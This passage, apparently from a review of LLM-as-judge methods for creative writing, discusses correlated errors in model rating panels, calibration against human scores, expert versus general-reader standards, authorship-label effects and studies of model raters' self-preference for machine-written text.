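Another idea is to average several model raters and hope that their errors cancel. Independent errors would. If the errors of *k* raters correlate at ρ on average, their mean is only as steady as the mean of this many independent raters:

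effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

However many raters join the panel, the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes. The correlation is highest when the panel is one model asked repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) puts it at 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models. At 0.95, ten votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes.

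Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

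Using more capable models can make the problem of shared errors worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters. Adding more independent raters helps only if they are also accurate. When weaker open models were added to a larger group of frontier models, the effective number of raters roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often than that of the three models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

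Unlike these tasks, fiction has no right answers, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in story scores. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three model raters agreed so closely on stories' creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness (with intraclass correlations of 0.86 to 0.94) that the researchers averaged their scores. Close agreement makes the average consistent but not necessarily accurate. The formula also covers only errors that vary from story to story. If every model on a panel scores a point too high, the average will be a point too high however many models are on it. A double-scored sample would reveal this, and a researcher can apply the difference estimator to a panel's average as easily as to one model's scores.

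### Sunkavalli's audit

The most thorough test of calibrating model raters against people used student essays. In an audit published in August 2026, Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, had each of twelve models score 2,377 essays three times. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays from American schools. The models were six versions of Claude, three of Amazon's Nova, two of Llama and one of Qwen. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

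On the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, was 30 points more lenient than the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 189 points more severe, a range of 219 points. The models' correlations with the human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56) and did not reveal these differences in severity. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the averages of two trained people differed by about 1%.

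Severity also shifted in all five of the model updates that Sunkavalli examined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched versions between two years could have mistaken either shift for a real change in its students' writing. Rescoring 20 fixed essays after each update would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

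One or two calls were enough to get highly consistent scores from a model. But on three of the four English sets, a second trained rater matched the first rater's scores at least as closely as the best model did, even when the model's scores were averaged over three calls.

Sunkavalli then tested calibration on the Portuguese essays, an exploratory step outside the registered plan. Subtracting each model's average error on ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167. Using 30 scored essays reduced it to 162, and using 100 reduced it to 160. The first ten essays gave most of the improvement, but most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

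Calibration made pass/fail decisions much more accurate, but many were still wrong. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap models, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

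### What may not carry over to fiction

The size of a correction doesn't carry over from one scoring setup to another. Nearly all of Sunkavalli's models were too severe, whereas in Kim and Oh's study GPT-4o gave every GPT-4 story top marks for elaboration. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores. A researcher scoring fiction therefore needs a sample of the same kind of stories scored by both humans and the model, with the same rubric and the same version of the model.

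The pattern of errors may differ too. On two of the English essay sets, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The pattern reversed on the set of long narrative essays, the closest of the four to fiction, where the best model also beat the second trained person. This is mildly encouraging for stories, but it comes from one set of school essays about real or imagined experiences, and a model that can rank those may not be able to rank accomplished fiction.

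A ceiling effect is a bigger obstacle. If a model gives every story a 5, its average is the same for the sample and the full set, so the corrected mean is just the readers' average for the sample. The correction does no harm, but the model's scores don't improve the estimate.

A correction can also become outdated. Training a writing model to score well with an LLM rater tends to widen the gap between that rater's scores and readers' scores. A correction based on stories from before the training would then leave the new stories' scores too high, so readers would have to score a new sample.

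Finally, essay graders work to an official standard, and trained graders differ little in severity. Fiction has no such standard, so the corrected score depends on who reads the sample. If novelists read the 60 stories, 3.5 estimates the average score novelists would have given all 1,000. Crowd workers might have given the same 60 stories an average of 4.2 instead of 3.4, which would raise the corrected mean to 4.3.

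## Whether experts or general readers should be the standard

A model rater can look badly biased next to one group of people and almost perfectly fair next to another. Suppose a model, a panel of editors and a panel of general readers all score the same stories out of 5:

| Raters | Human stories | Machine stories | Machine minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 |
| Editors | 3.6 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
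| General readers | 3.3 | 3.8 | +0.5 |

The model favours machine stories by 1.2 points if the editors are the standard, but by only 0.1 points if general readers are. Which figure is the model's real bias can't be determined statistically, because it depends on whose opinion the scores should predict.

### Stories from three cue words

Real panels have split in much this way. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, 60 people and 60 language models each wrote four stories of at most five sentences. Every story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot (here, stamping a letter and sending it). The researchers dropped stories that were much too short or too long, which left 431. Three groups then scored them for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness:

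| Raters | Stories scored | Agreement within the group (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 431 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 96 general readers, five per story | 273 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 431 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The general readers and the models (all now outdated versions) rated the machine stories as more creative than the human ones. The experts' ratings generally followed automatic measures of the text, on which the human stories scored higher for novelty, surprise and diversity. Signs of complex language, such as the number of words, drove the ratings of the general readers and the models, while the experts paid more attention to complexity of meaning.

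Siding with the automatic measures doesn't prove the experts right, because the measures are crude. The one for novelty is:

novelty = 2 × |*D*(story) − *D*(all stories)|

Here *D* is the average distance in meaning between a text's main words, as a language model represents them. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a story counts as equally novel whether its words are unusually close or unusually far apart in meaning.

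The evidence on diversity is easier to interpret. No five-word phrase that the researchers list for the human stories appeared more than twice. In the machine stories, which numbered at most 240, "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times and "in the heart of a" another 20. An expert who read the whole set would have seen one of these phrases about fifty times. The general readers scored about fourteen stories each, so if half of those were by models, each reader would have seen one of the phrases only once or twice. The experts could have grown tired of the phrase simply because they read more stories, so the amount they read may explain their different verdict as much as their expertise does.

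Both experts were psychology graduate students with some creative writing experience, whom Kaufman and Baer would probably call quasi-experts. They did agree with each other more than the general readers did, though. If the reported ICCs describe averaged scores, the ICC for two individual experts would be 0.45 to 0.82, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 for two individual general readers.

### Different readers, or different stories?

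*The Reader is the Metric* looks for the same split across five older datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, the researchers trained a simple statistical model that used 17 measurable features, including sentence length, vocabulary variety and changes in mood, to predict which of two texts that person preferred. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions. One group, mostly general readers, responded to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how a theme develops, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

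This may overstate the difference between the readers, because experts and general readers did not read the same texts. Business students read film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model. If those synopses differed mainly in readability, readability would predict anyone's preferences among them. The experts read either synopses by the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4, or the *New Yorker* stories that Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts strongly preferred. The human writers were also much stronger in the studies with experts, which could explain some of the experts' preference for human writing.

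*When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a comparison in which writing experts preferred human-written work to AI writing produced from simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the AI's. After the researchers trained a model on real authors' books, even the experts often preferred its writing, for both style and quality. So experts don't simply dislike machine prose, and the gap between their preferences and those of general readers may shrink or vanish with a different writing system.

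### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The best-known evidence on general readers comes from *Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Marketplace's December radio item, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), covers the same study and reports no data from other readers.

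According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports the effect sizes, though it wrongly states that everyone read all six stories. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Believing that a person had written a ChatGPT story added a further 3%.

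With about 280 readers per story, the study measures the appeal of these six stories very precisely. It says much less about human and machine fiction in general, since each side has only three stories. If *k* is the number of stories by each kind of author, *n* the number of readers for each kind, and σ² a variance, then:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(stories) / *k* + 2σ²(readers) / *n*

Suppose readers use a five-point scale, their scores for the same story have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the true averages of stories by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of 0.3. With three stories and 841 readers on each side, the variance of the difference between the two sides' averages is 0.060 from the stories plus 0.003 from the readers, which gives a standard error of 0.25. A 6% lead over an average of 3.5 would be 0.21 points, less than one standard error. Doubling the number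 of readers would reduce the variance by under 3%, but doubling the number of stories would nearly halve it. If each machine story had an even chance of beating its human counterpart, ChatGPT would win all three contests one time in eight.

Six stories are enough to show that ChatGPT can write fiction that general readers like as much as some human fiction, but too few to show that readers generally prefer machine fiction. Three other human authors might have reversed the result. An informal test described in PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* has the same limitation. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, and readers preferred the machine-written ones to those by award-winning authors. Many of his blog's readers probably know the genre well, so the term "general reader" covers a wide range of experience.

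Sears and Weisberg also tested whether people could recognise machine fiction. In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and chose which one a person had written. About 39% chose correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other. The researchers describe people as "unable to tell the difference" (quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, 2026). The 52% is consistent with guessing, but 39% is too low for that if roughly half of the 905 took part in each experiment. Readers in that experiment did notice a difference, but most took the ChatGPT story for the human one. People did better if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew fiction well.

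### What an authorship label does

The evidence for the label's effect is stronger than the evidence from comparing human and machine authors. The researchers could compare readers who were told different things about the same text, so the choice of stories can't explain the difference. If the label's 3% effect is the same for both kinds of story, openly labelled machine stories would still have been rated about 3% higher for quality than openly labelled human ones, instead of 6%.

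Other experiments also found a bias against writing believed to be by AI. Before ChatGPT's release, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave 325 people a piece of contemporary fiction, and those who believed that an AI had written it felt less absorbed in the story. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a much larger project, with 16 experiments and more than 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers thought less of identical writing when they believed AI was involved. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, calls the penalty "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The team tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

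Authorship labels affect models' judgments more than people's. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, 556 people and a panel of models chose which of two short texts better captured a particular style. The texts were rewrites in the manner of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial anecdote in many ways, so this is evidence about style more than storytelling. Labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the text labelled human, and the models' choices by 34.3 points. In a second test with models from several families, the shift was 25.8 points.

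A researcher who wants to know how good the text is should therefore hide the author from both human and LLM raters. One who wants to predict how the public will receive a book openly sold as AI-written needs to show the label, since buyers will see it too. Hiding the author also works less well when raters can guess who wrote the text. In the cue-word study, experts identified machine stories much more reliably than general readers did. If those experts also disliked machine writing on principle, they could have scored it lower even without a label. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess the author after each rating. If an expert gives low scores even to machine stories mistaken for human work, the expert is probably reacting to the writing.

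### Human, machine and joint endings

Experts don't always prefer human writing. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) recruited 60 readers with backgrounds in Japanese literature, creative writing or publishing, and kept 58 after removing invalid responses. They took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each one four endings: the writer's own, one ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one it wrote from a detailed prompt, and one the writer and ChatGPT-4 wrote together. Readers ranked the four endings of every story without knowing which was which. First place earned 10 points, second 7, third 4 and fourth 1.

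| Ending | Mean total over 25 stories | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer with ChatGPT-4 | 145.0 | 2.40 |
| Writer alone | 139.6 | 2.47 |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed prompt | 134.6 | 2.54 |
| ChatGPT-4, opening only | 130.7 | 2.59 |

The average ranks, calculated from the totals, are all close to the 2.50 that random ranking would give. Only the gap between the top and bottom rows was clearly statistically significant. The overall effect of the type of ending became marginal (p = 0.066) when the analysis allowed for differences between stories, although this study had 25 stories, compared with six in Villanova.

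Asano and Bastos find the spread of the scores more striking than the averages. Totals varied most for the writers' own endings and least for the joint endings, and they conclude that human writing attracts both the strongest enthusiasts and the harshest critics, while AI reduces variance. This is plausible, but the totals are weak evidence for it. The totals ran from roughly 106 to 169, and a reader who ranked all the endings at random would produce a total between 105 and 170 about 95% of the time. The analysis also found no sign that some participants scored higher than others, but it couldn't have found any, because every ranking adds up to the same 22 points.

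Focus groups held afterwards with seven participants give the idea some support. The participants described the joint endings as polished and safe but short on originality. They also said that because the passages were so short, they had paid more attention to wording and scene changes than to theme, unlike in their normal reading. These experts were judging fragments, and ChatGPT-4 had a human opening to imitate, so the result doesn't contradict the large gap that Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts found between whole stories.

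### The case for each standard

The argument for experts is that some faults are visible only to people who have read a lot and read closely. A phrase is a cliché because many other texts use it, so a reader who hasn't read those texts may find it fresh. Less experienced readers may also miss incoherence when the sentences are smooth. Experts also tend to agree with each other more than general readers do, so a researcher needs fewer of them to get a stable average. But their agreement may come from a shared education. Two experts who learned to distrust adjectives in the same workshop will both mark them down, whether or not general readers mind them.

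General readers are a reasonable standard because most fiction is written for them. If thousands of people enjoy a story, an editor's complaint about its imagery doesn't make their enjoyment a mistake. But studies usually measure first impressions. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who had no part in the Villanova study, suggests in Il Foglio that AI models learn to resemble an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to nearly everyone. That helps when each participant reads one story, but the appeal may fade for someone who reads a machine story every night and finds that the tenth is again set in the heart of a bustling city. A fair test of what general readers like would give them many stories by the same author, and their judgments might then move closer to the experts'.

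Whether experts or general readers are the right standard depends on the purpose of the ratings. A literary magazine that uses a model to sort submissions should compare the model's ratings with its editors' ratings, and a company that generates bedtime stories should compare its model's ratings with those of parents and children. A study of writing ability in general should report both groups separately. In the example at the start, averaging the editors' 3.0 and the general readers' 3.8 for machine stories would give 3.4, which represents neither group.

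### Telling carelessness from taste

General readers' low agreement is a reason to discount their scores only if it comes from careless reading. In 2021, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues had English teachers and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, score stories by people and by GPT-2. Even after strict screening, the workers could not tell the two apart in quality, though the teachers could. The workers' judgements improved when they saw a machine story beside a human one, so part of the problem was that they had nothing to compare each story with. GPT-2's stories were often incoherent, so failing to prefer the human ones was a clear sign of poor rating. Today's machine stories are more fluent, so readers who don't prefer the human ones could be rating carefully and reporting their real preference.

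Skimming can explain why general readers sometimes prefer machine stories. Someone who reads every third sentence will notice rich vocabulary but miss a contradiction in the plot. Random clicking can't explain the preference, because it pulls the average ratings for both kinds of story together. Time pressure makes skimming a risk for experts too. Asano and Bastos's participants spent 60 to 150 minutes on 100 endings, so the fastest had an average of at most 36 seconds for each, including any time spent reading the openings.

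Having people score the same stories twice, which separates taste from noise, also shows how large each one is. After removing differences in severity, the variance of single scores has a part that all readers share, *S*, a part due to each reader's lasting taste, *T*, and noise, *E*. Then:

correlation between two readers = *S* / (*S* + *T* + *E*)

correlation of one reader with himself or herself = (*S* + *T*) / (*S* + *T* + *E*)

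The difference between the two correlations is the share of the variance that comes from taste. Two panels with equally poor agreement can turn out to be quite different:

| Panel | Two readers | Same reader twice | Taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5% | 65% |
| Divided in taste | 0.30 | 0.75 | 45% | 25% |

Adding readers would solve the first panel's problem. In the second panel, it would only give a more precise average of opinions that really differ, and the researcher would learn more by reporting the groups within the panel. The gap between the two sessions has to be long enough for people to forget their first scores, since remembering them makes people's tastes look more consistent than they are. The prediction method from *The Reader is the Metric* is another check. If a reader's past choices predict their choices on new stories better than other readers'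 choices do, the difference between readers is lasting and can't be noise.

Neither check catches readers who skim consistently, because someone who always rewards long words will do so again next month. To catch them, the researcher can include a few damaged stories, such as one with a paragraph pasted in from a different story. Careful readers of almost any taste should mark these down. A stronger design gives experts and general readers the same stories, in equal numbers and without authors' names, and has a random half of each group answer questions about the plot before scoring. If the gap between the groups closes among those who answered the questions, it came from how closely people read, but if it stays, the two groups want different things from fiction. For this to work, each person has to score dozens of stories, whereas Tutone and colleagues' volunteers averaged fewer than four.

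## Whether model raters favour machine-written fiction, and why

The claim that model raters are biased towards machine writing can mean that a model overrates its own text (self-preference), text by its family, meaning other models from the same developer, or text by any language model. A machine-written story may also score higher than a human-written one because it is better, and human readers' scores are needed to show how much of the difference is due to quality.

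Suppose a model and a panel of readers score the same stories out of 5:

| Author | Readers | Model | Model minus readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Another company's model | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| A model from the rater's family | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| The rater itself | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The model rates its own stories a full point higher than stories written by people. Human readers also rate the model's stories higher, by 0.2 points, so that part of the gap may reflect quality. Another 0.5 points come from a preference for machine text, because the model overrates a competitor's stories by 0.5 points more than it overrates people's. Preference for its own model family adds 0.1 points, and preference for its own stories adds 0.2. The 0.4 in the top row is leniency, which applies to every author and so doesn't affect the gap.

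A researcher can avoid self-preference by choosing a rater from a company whose models wrote none of the stories. That choice would not remove a general preference for machine text, which every available model rater might share.

### Llama's scores for human and machine stories

Tutone and colleagues had people and Llama 3.3 70B score 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five models from 2025, without telling either who wrote them. In the table, the last column takes Llama's preference for the machine stories and subtracts the preference that people showed:

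| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, machine stories | Llama's extra preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.45 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.45 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.38 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.32 |
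| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.23 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.17 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | −0.23 |

People scored the machine stories significantly higher on only two of the eleven qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and with eleven tests, the result for authenticity (p = 0.025) could easily be due to chance. Llama scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven.

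The overall creativity scores are poor evidence of whether Llama is biased towards machine-written stories. Llama rated the machine stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones, and people rated them 0.11 points higher. Llama scored both kinds about 1.7 points higher than people did, so it showed no extra preference for the machine stories. But it gave all 100 machine stories a 5, the top score, and the 100 human stories an average of about 4.9, so the limit of the scale may hide a larger preference.

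The better evidence comes from qualities on which Llama's scores had more room to differ. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, Llama's extra preference for machine-written fiction exceeds two standard errors for novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity. The figure for usefulness means little because the rubric defines usefulness as fit to the writing prompt, and the instructions that Tutone and colleagues publish give Llama the story without the prompt.

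Llama showed a preference for machine text, though Tutone and colleagues call the result a "self-preference bias". Llama comes from Meta, and the five models that wrote the stories came from other companies, so Llama was not scoring its own work or that of a related model. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rater and that others may be biased to a different degree.

The human and machine stories were also written for different prompts. Both sets were drawn at random from the same collection, so neither had a systematic advantage, but chance differences between them add some noise. The machine stories had to be 200 to 500 words, a limit the Reddit writers didn't have.

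Translation is a more serious problem. Because 105 of the 115 participants were native Italian speakers, many may have read the human stories in Gemini 3 Pro's translation, with the original plots but machine-written prose. If the translation smoothed out clumsy sentences, it would have raised people's scores for the human stories and narrowed the gap between their ratings of human and machine fiction. Llama, whose instructions were in English, probably scored the originals, so part of its stronger preference for machine fiction could come from reading a different version.

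Llama was also poor at telling which human stories people liked. On these stories, the Kendall correlation between its scores and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the human scores were noisy, and even a perfect rater would have correlated only modestly with them. But that noise affects every quality, so it can't easily explain why Llama did so much worse on surprise than on elaboration.

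Creativity scores from people and from Llama also seem to reflect different qualities. People's scores correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Llama's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. People also rated machine stories furthest ahead of human ones on elaboration, so a rater that equates rich detail with creativity will tend to favour machine stories, whichever model wrote them.

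*Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested raters that did score their own work. The study used 997 human stories from an earlier experiment, each four to six sentences long and built around three cue words. GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each wrote 1,071 more from the same cues. Each model then rated the creativity of the human stories and its own from 1 to 5, four times. GPT-3.5 never gave its own stories less than a 3. The published figures imply that Sonnet gave a 4 or 5 to about 86% of its own stories and about 61% of the human ones.

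This looks like self-preference, but these data are not enough to confirm it. No people rated the machine stories, so it's possible that they were better, especially as the human writers had only four minutes for each story. Neither model rated the other's stories, so the ratings could also reflect a preference for machine text in general. Length could explain part of GPT-3.5's preference, because its stories averaged 121 words and the human ones 71, and longer stories tend to get higher creativity ratings. Length can't explain Sonnet's preference, because Sonnet's stories averaged only 54 words.

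### Self-preference after a control for mistakes

The best-known work on self-preference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They studied news summaries and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly. Later researchers controlled for quality by counting only cases in which a model chose its own answer over a better one.

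A model that answers a question badly is also likely to judge answers to that question badly. When such a model picks its own answer over a better one, it could be favouring its own work or just guessing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They start with a question on which the rater's own answer is inferior to a reference answer by another model, and record the probability that the rater chooses its own. Then they replace the rater's answer with a third model's, which is also inferior to the reference, and record the probability again:

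self-preference = P(rater chooses its own inferior answer) − P(rater chooses another model's inferior answer)

A rater that guesses will choose either inferior answer half the time and score zero. They applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Tutone and colleagues used:

| Task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's inferior answer | Self-preference |
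|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Programming | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

All three figures in the first column would have counted as self-preference without the control. Once it is applied, Llama shows no self-preference in maths, but it shows more on the knowledge questions than any other model does on any task in the main results. Across all models and tasks, self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of 54 combinations.

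The paper describes its headline figure of 89.6% in two ways. The abstract seems to say that the surviving results contain 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier work, while the introduction attributes 89.6% of it to the raters' uncertainty. The results support the introduction, since the control reduces the measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% when news summaries are excluded. The conclusion likewise says that only 10.4% exceeds the control.

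That percentage can make self-preference sound more negligible than it is. A rater choosing at random would have scored 50% on the old measure, so much of what the control removes is guesswork. The remaining self-preference can be large, and it tends to grow with model size. On the knowledge questions, it rose from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the largest. Having raters reason before they voted didn't reliably reduce it. Doing so cut Llama 3.3's figure on the knowledge questions to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on the maths problems from −2.8 to 18.4.

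On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, self-preference reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often than their own. This may be partly because the control matches summaries only roughly. GPT-5 must judge both summaries worse than the same reference, but one can be slightly worse and the other much worse. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

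None of these tasks involves scoring fiction. For the more subjective ones, other models rather than people decided which answer was inferior. The control also can't detect a preference for machine text, because a model wrote the substitute answer too, so a rater that overrated all machine writing equally would get a score of zero. Roytburg and colleagues' results therefore weaken the case for self-preference without contradicting Tutone and colleagues' findings.

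Family preference seems small where researchers have measured it. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded substitutes from the rater's own family, their average result changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a large model chooses feedback by a smaller model of its own family with how often raters from other families choose the same feedback. Gemma chose its family's feedback 3.8 points more often than the others did and Llama 2.6 points more, but Qwen 2.8 points less. Because every rater judges the same texts, better feedback can't explain these differences. But the texts were comments on stories, and good comments may have little in common with good fiction.

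Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, report no self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now outdated, wrote 300 short uses for objects such as a fork or a paperclip, and each model rated all of them for creativity. Their evidence is that the four raters gave similar average scores to each model's uses.

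Similar averages don't rule out a modest bias. If three raters give an author the same average and the author's own rating is higher by an amount *b*, the standard deviation of the four ratings is *b*/2. When the models scored all the uses of an object together, the standard deviations on the five-point scale ran from 0.09 to 0.16, so each author could have rated its own uses up to about 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than the others did. The uses were only about five words long, probably too short to have a recognisable style. The set contained no human-written uses, so the experiment couldn't have detected a preference for machine text.

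### Machine text against human text outside fiction

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested the wider preference directly. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films, and had language models write their own versions. Five models, now outdated, then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. Each pair described the same item, once in human and once in machine prose. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made similar choices without knowing who wrote what. With GPT-4 as the writer, people and models chose the machine version this often:

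| Item | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

The difference was smallest for film plots, the closest of the three to fiction. It almost disappeared when GPT-3.5 was the writer: people chose the machine's film summaries 57% of the time, and models chose them 56% of the time.

Even the 12-point difference may be too high, because people could answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. An earlier version of the work, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the counts for products and papers. For GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the machine version 167 times, the human version 88 times and neither 24 times. The machine version therefore got 60% of all answers, which is the figure reported, but 65% of the actual choices. If the later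 percentages use the same formula and people had no preference for one film in ten, their 58% would become 64%, which would remove about half of the difference for films.

In the earlier version, the other models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least as often as GPT-4 did, so this isn't self-preference. GPT-4 chose them 88% of the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B 89%, and Mixtral 8x22B 95%. In the earlier version's subtitle, models favour "Their Own Generated Content", which the published version changes to communications generated by language models in general.

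In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's. They agree with their critics that the human panel needs to be larger and more varied. They also argue that it is a mistake for a model to treat smooth prose as a sign of a better product. That is true of a toaster, which is equally good however someone describes it, but not of a story, because its prose is part of what the reader gets. A rater that rewards polished sentences in fiction might therefore be right, and only a comparison with readers can show that it rewards them too much.

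### Recognition and familiarity

One explanation, suggested by Panickssery and colleagues' work, is that a model recognises its own text and so rates it higher. This can't explain Llama's preference, because Llama wrote none of the stories. A broader explanation might be that models recognise machine writing in general and favour it.

Model raters probably favour unlabelled machine stories because of the writing itself, not because of a belief about the author. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) reports label experiments with Queneau's *Exercises in Style* in which 14 models each judged texts by all 14. An "AI-generated" label counted against a text no matter which model had written it. If recognising machine prose had the same effect as reading the label, it would lower a story's score.

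One candidate is familiarity. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which summarises how unexpected a text's tokens are to a model on average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each one, given the tokens before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Models tend to write text to which they assign high probability, so their own writing usually has low perplexity for them.

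Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether low perplexity accounts for self-preference. They had older models judge pairs of replies that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. They grouped the pairs by difference in perplexity and compared how often the models and the voters chose each reply. Four of the six models, including Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. For most of the models, it made little difference whether a low-perplexity reply was their own or another model's.

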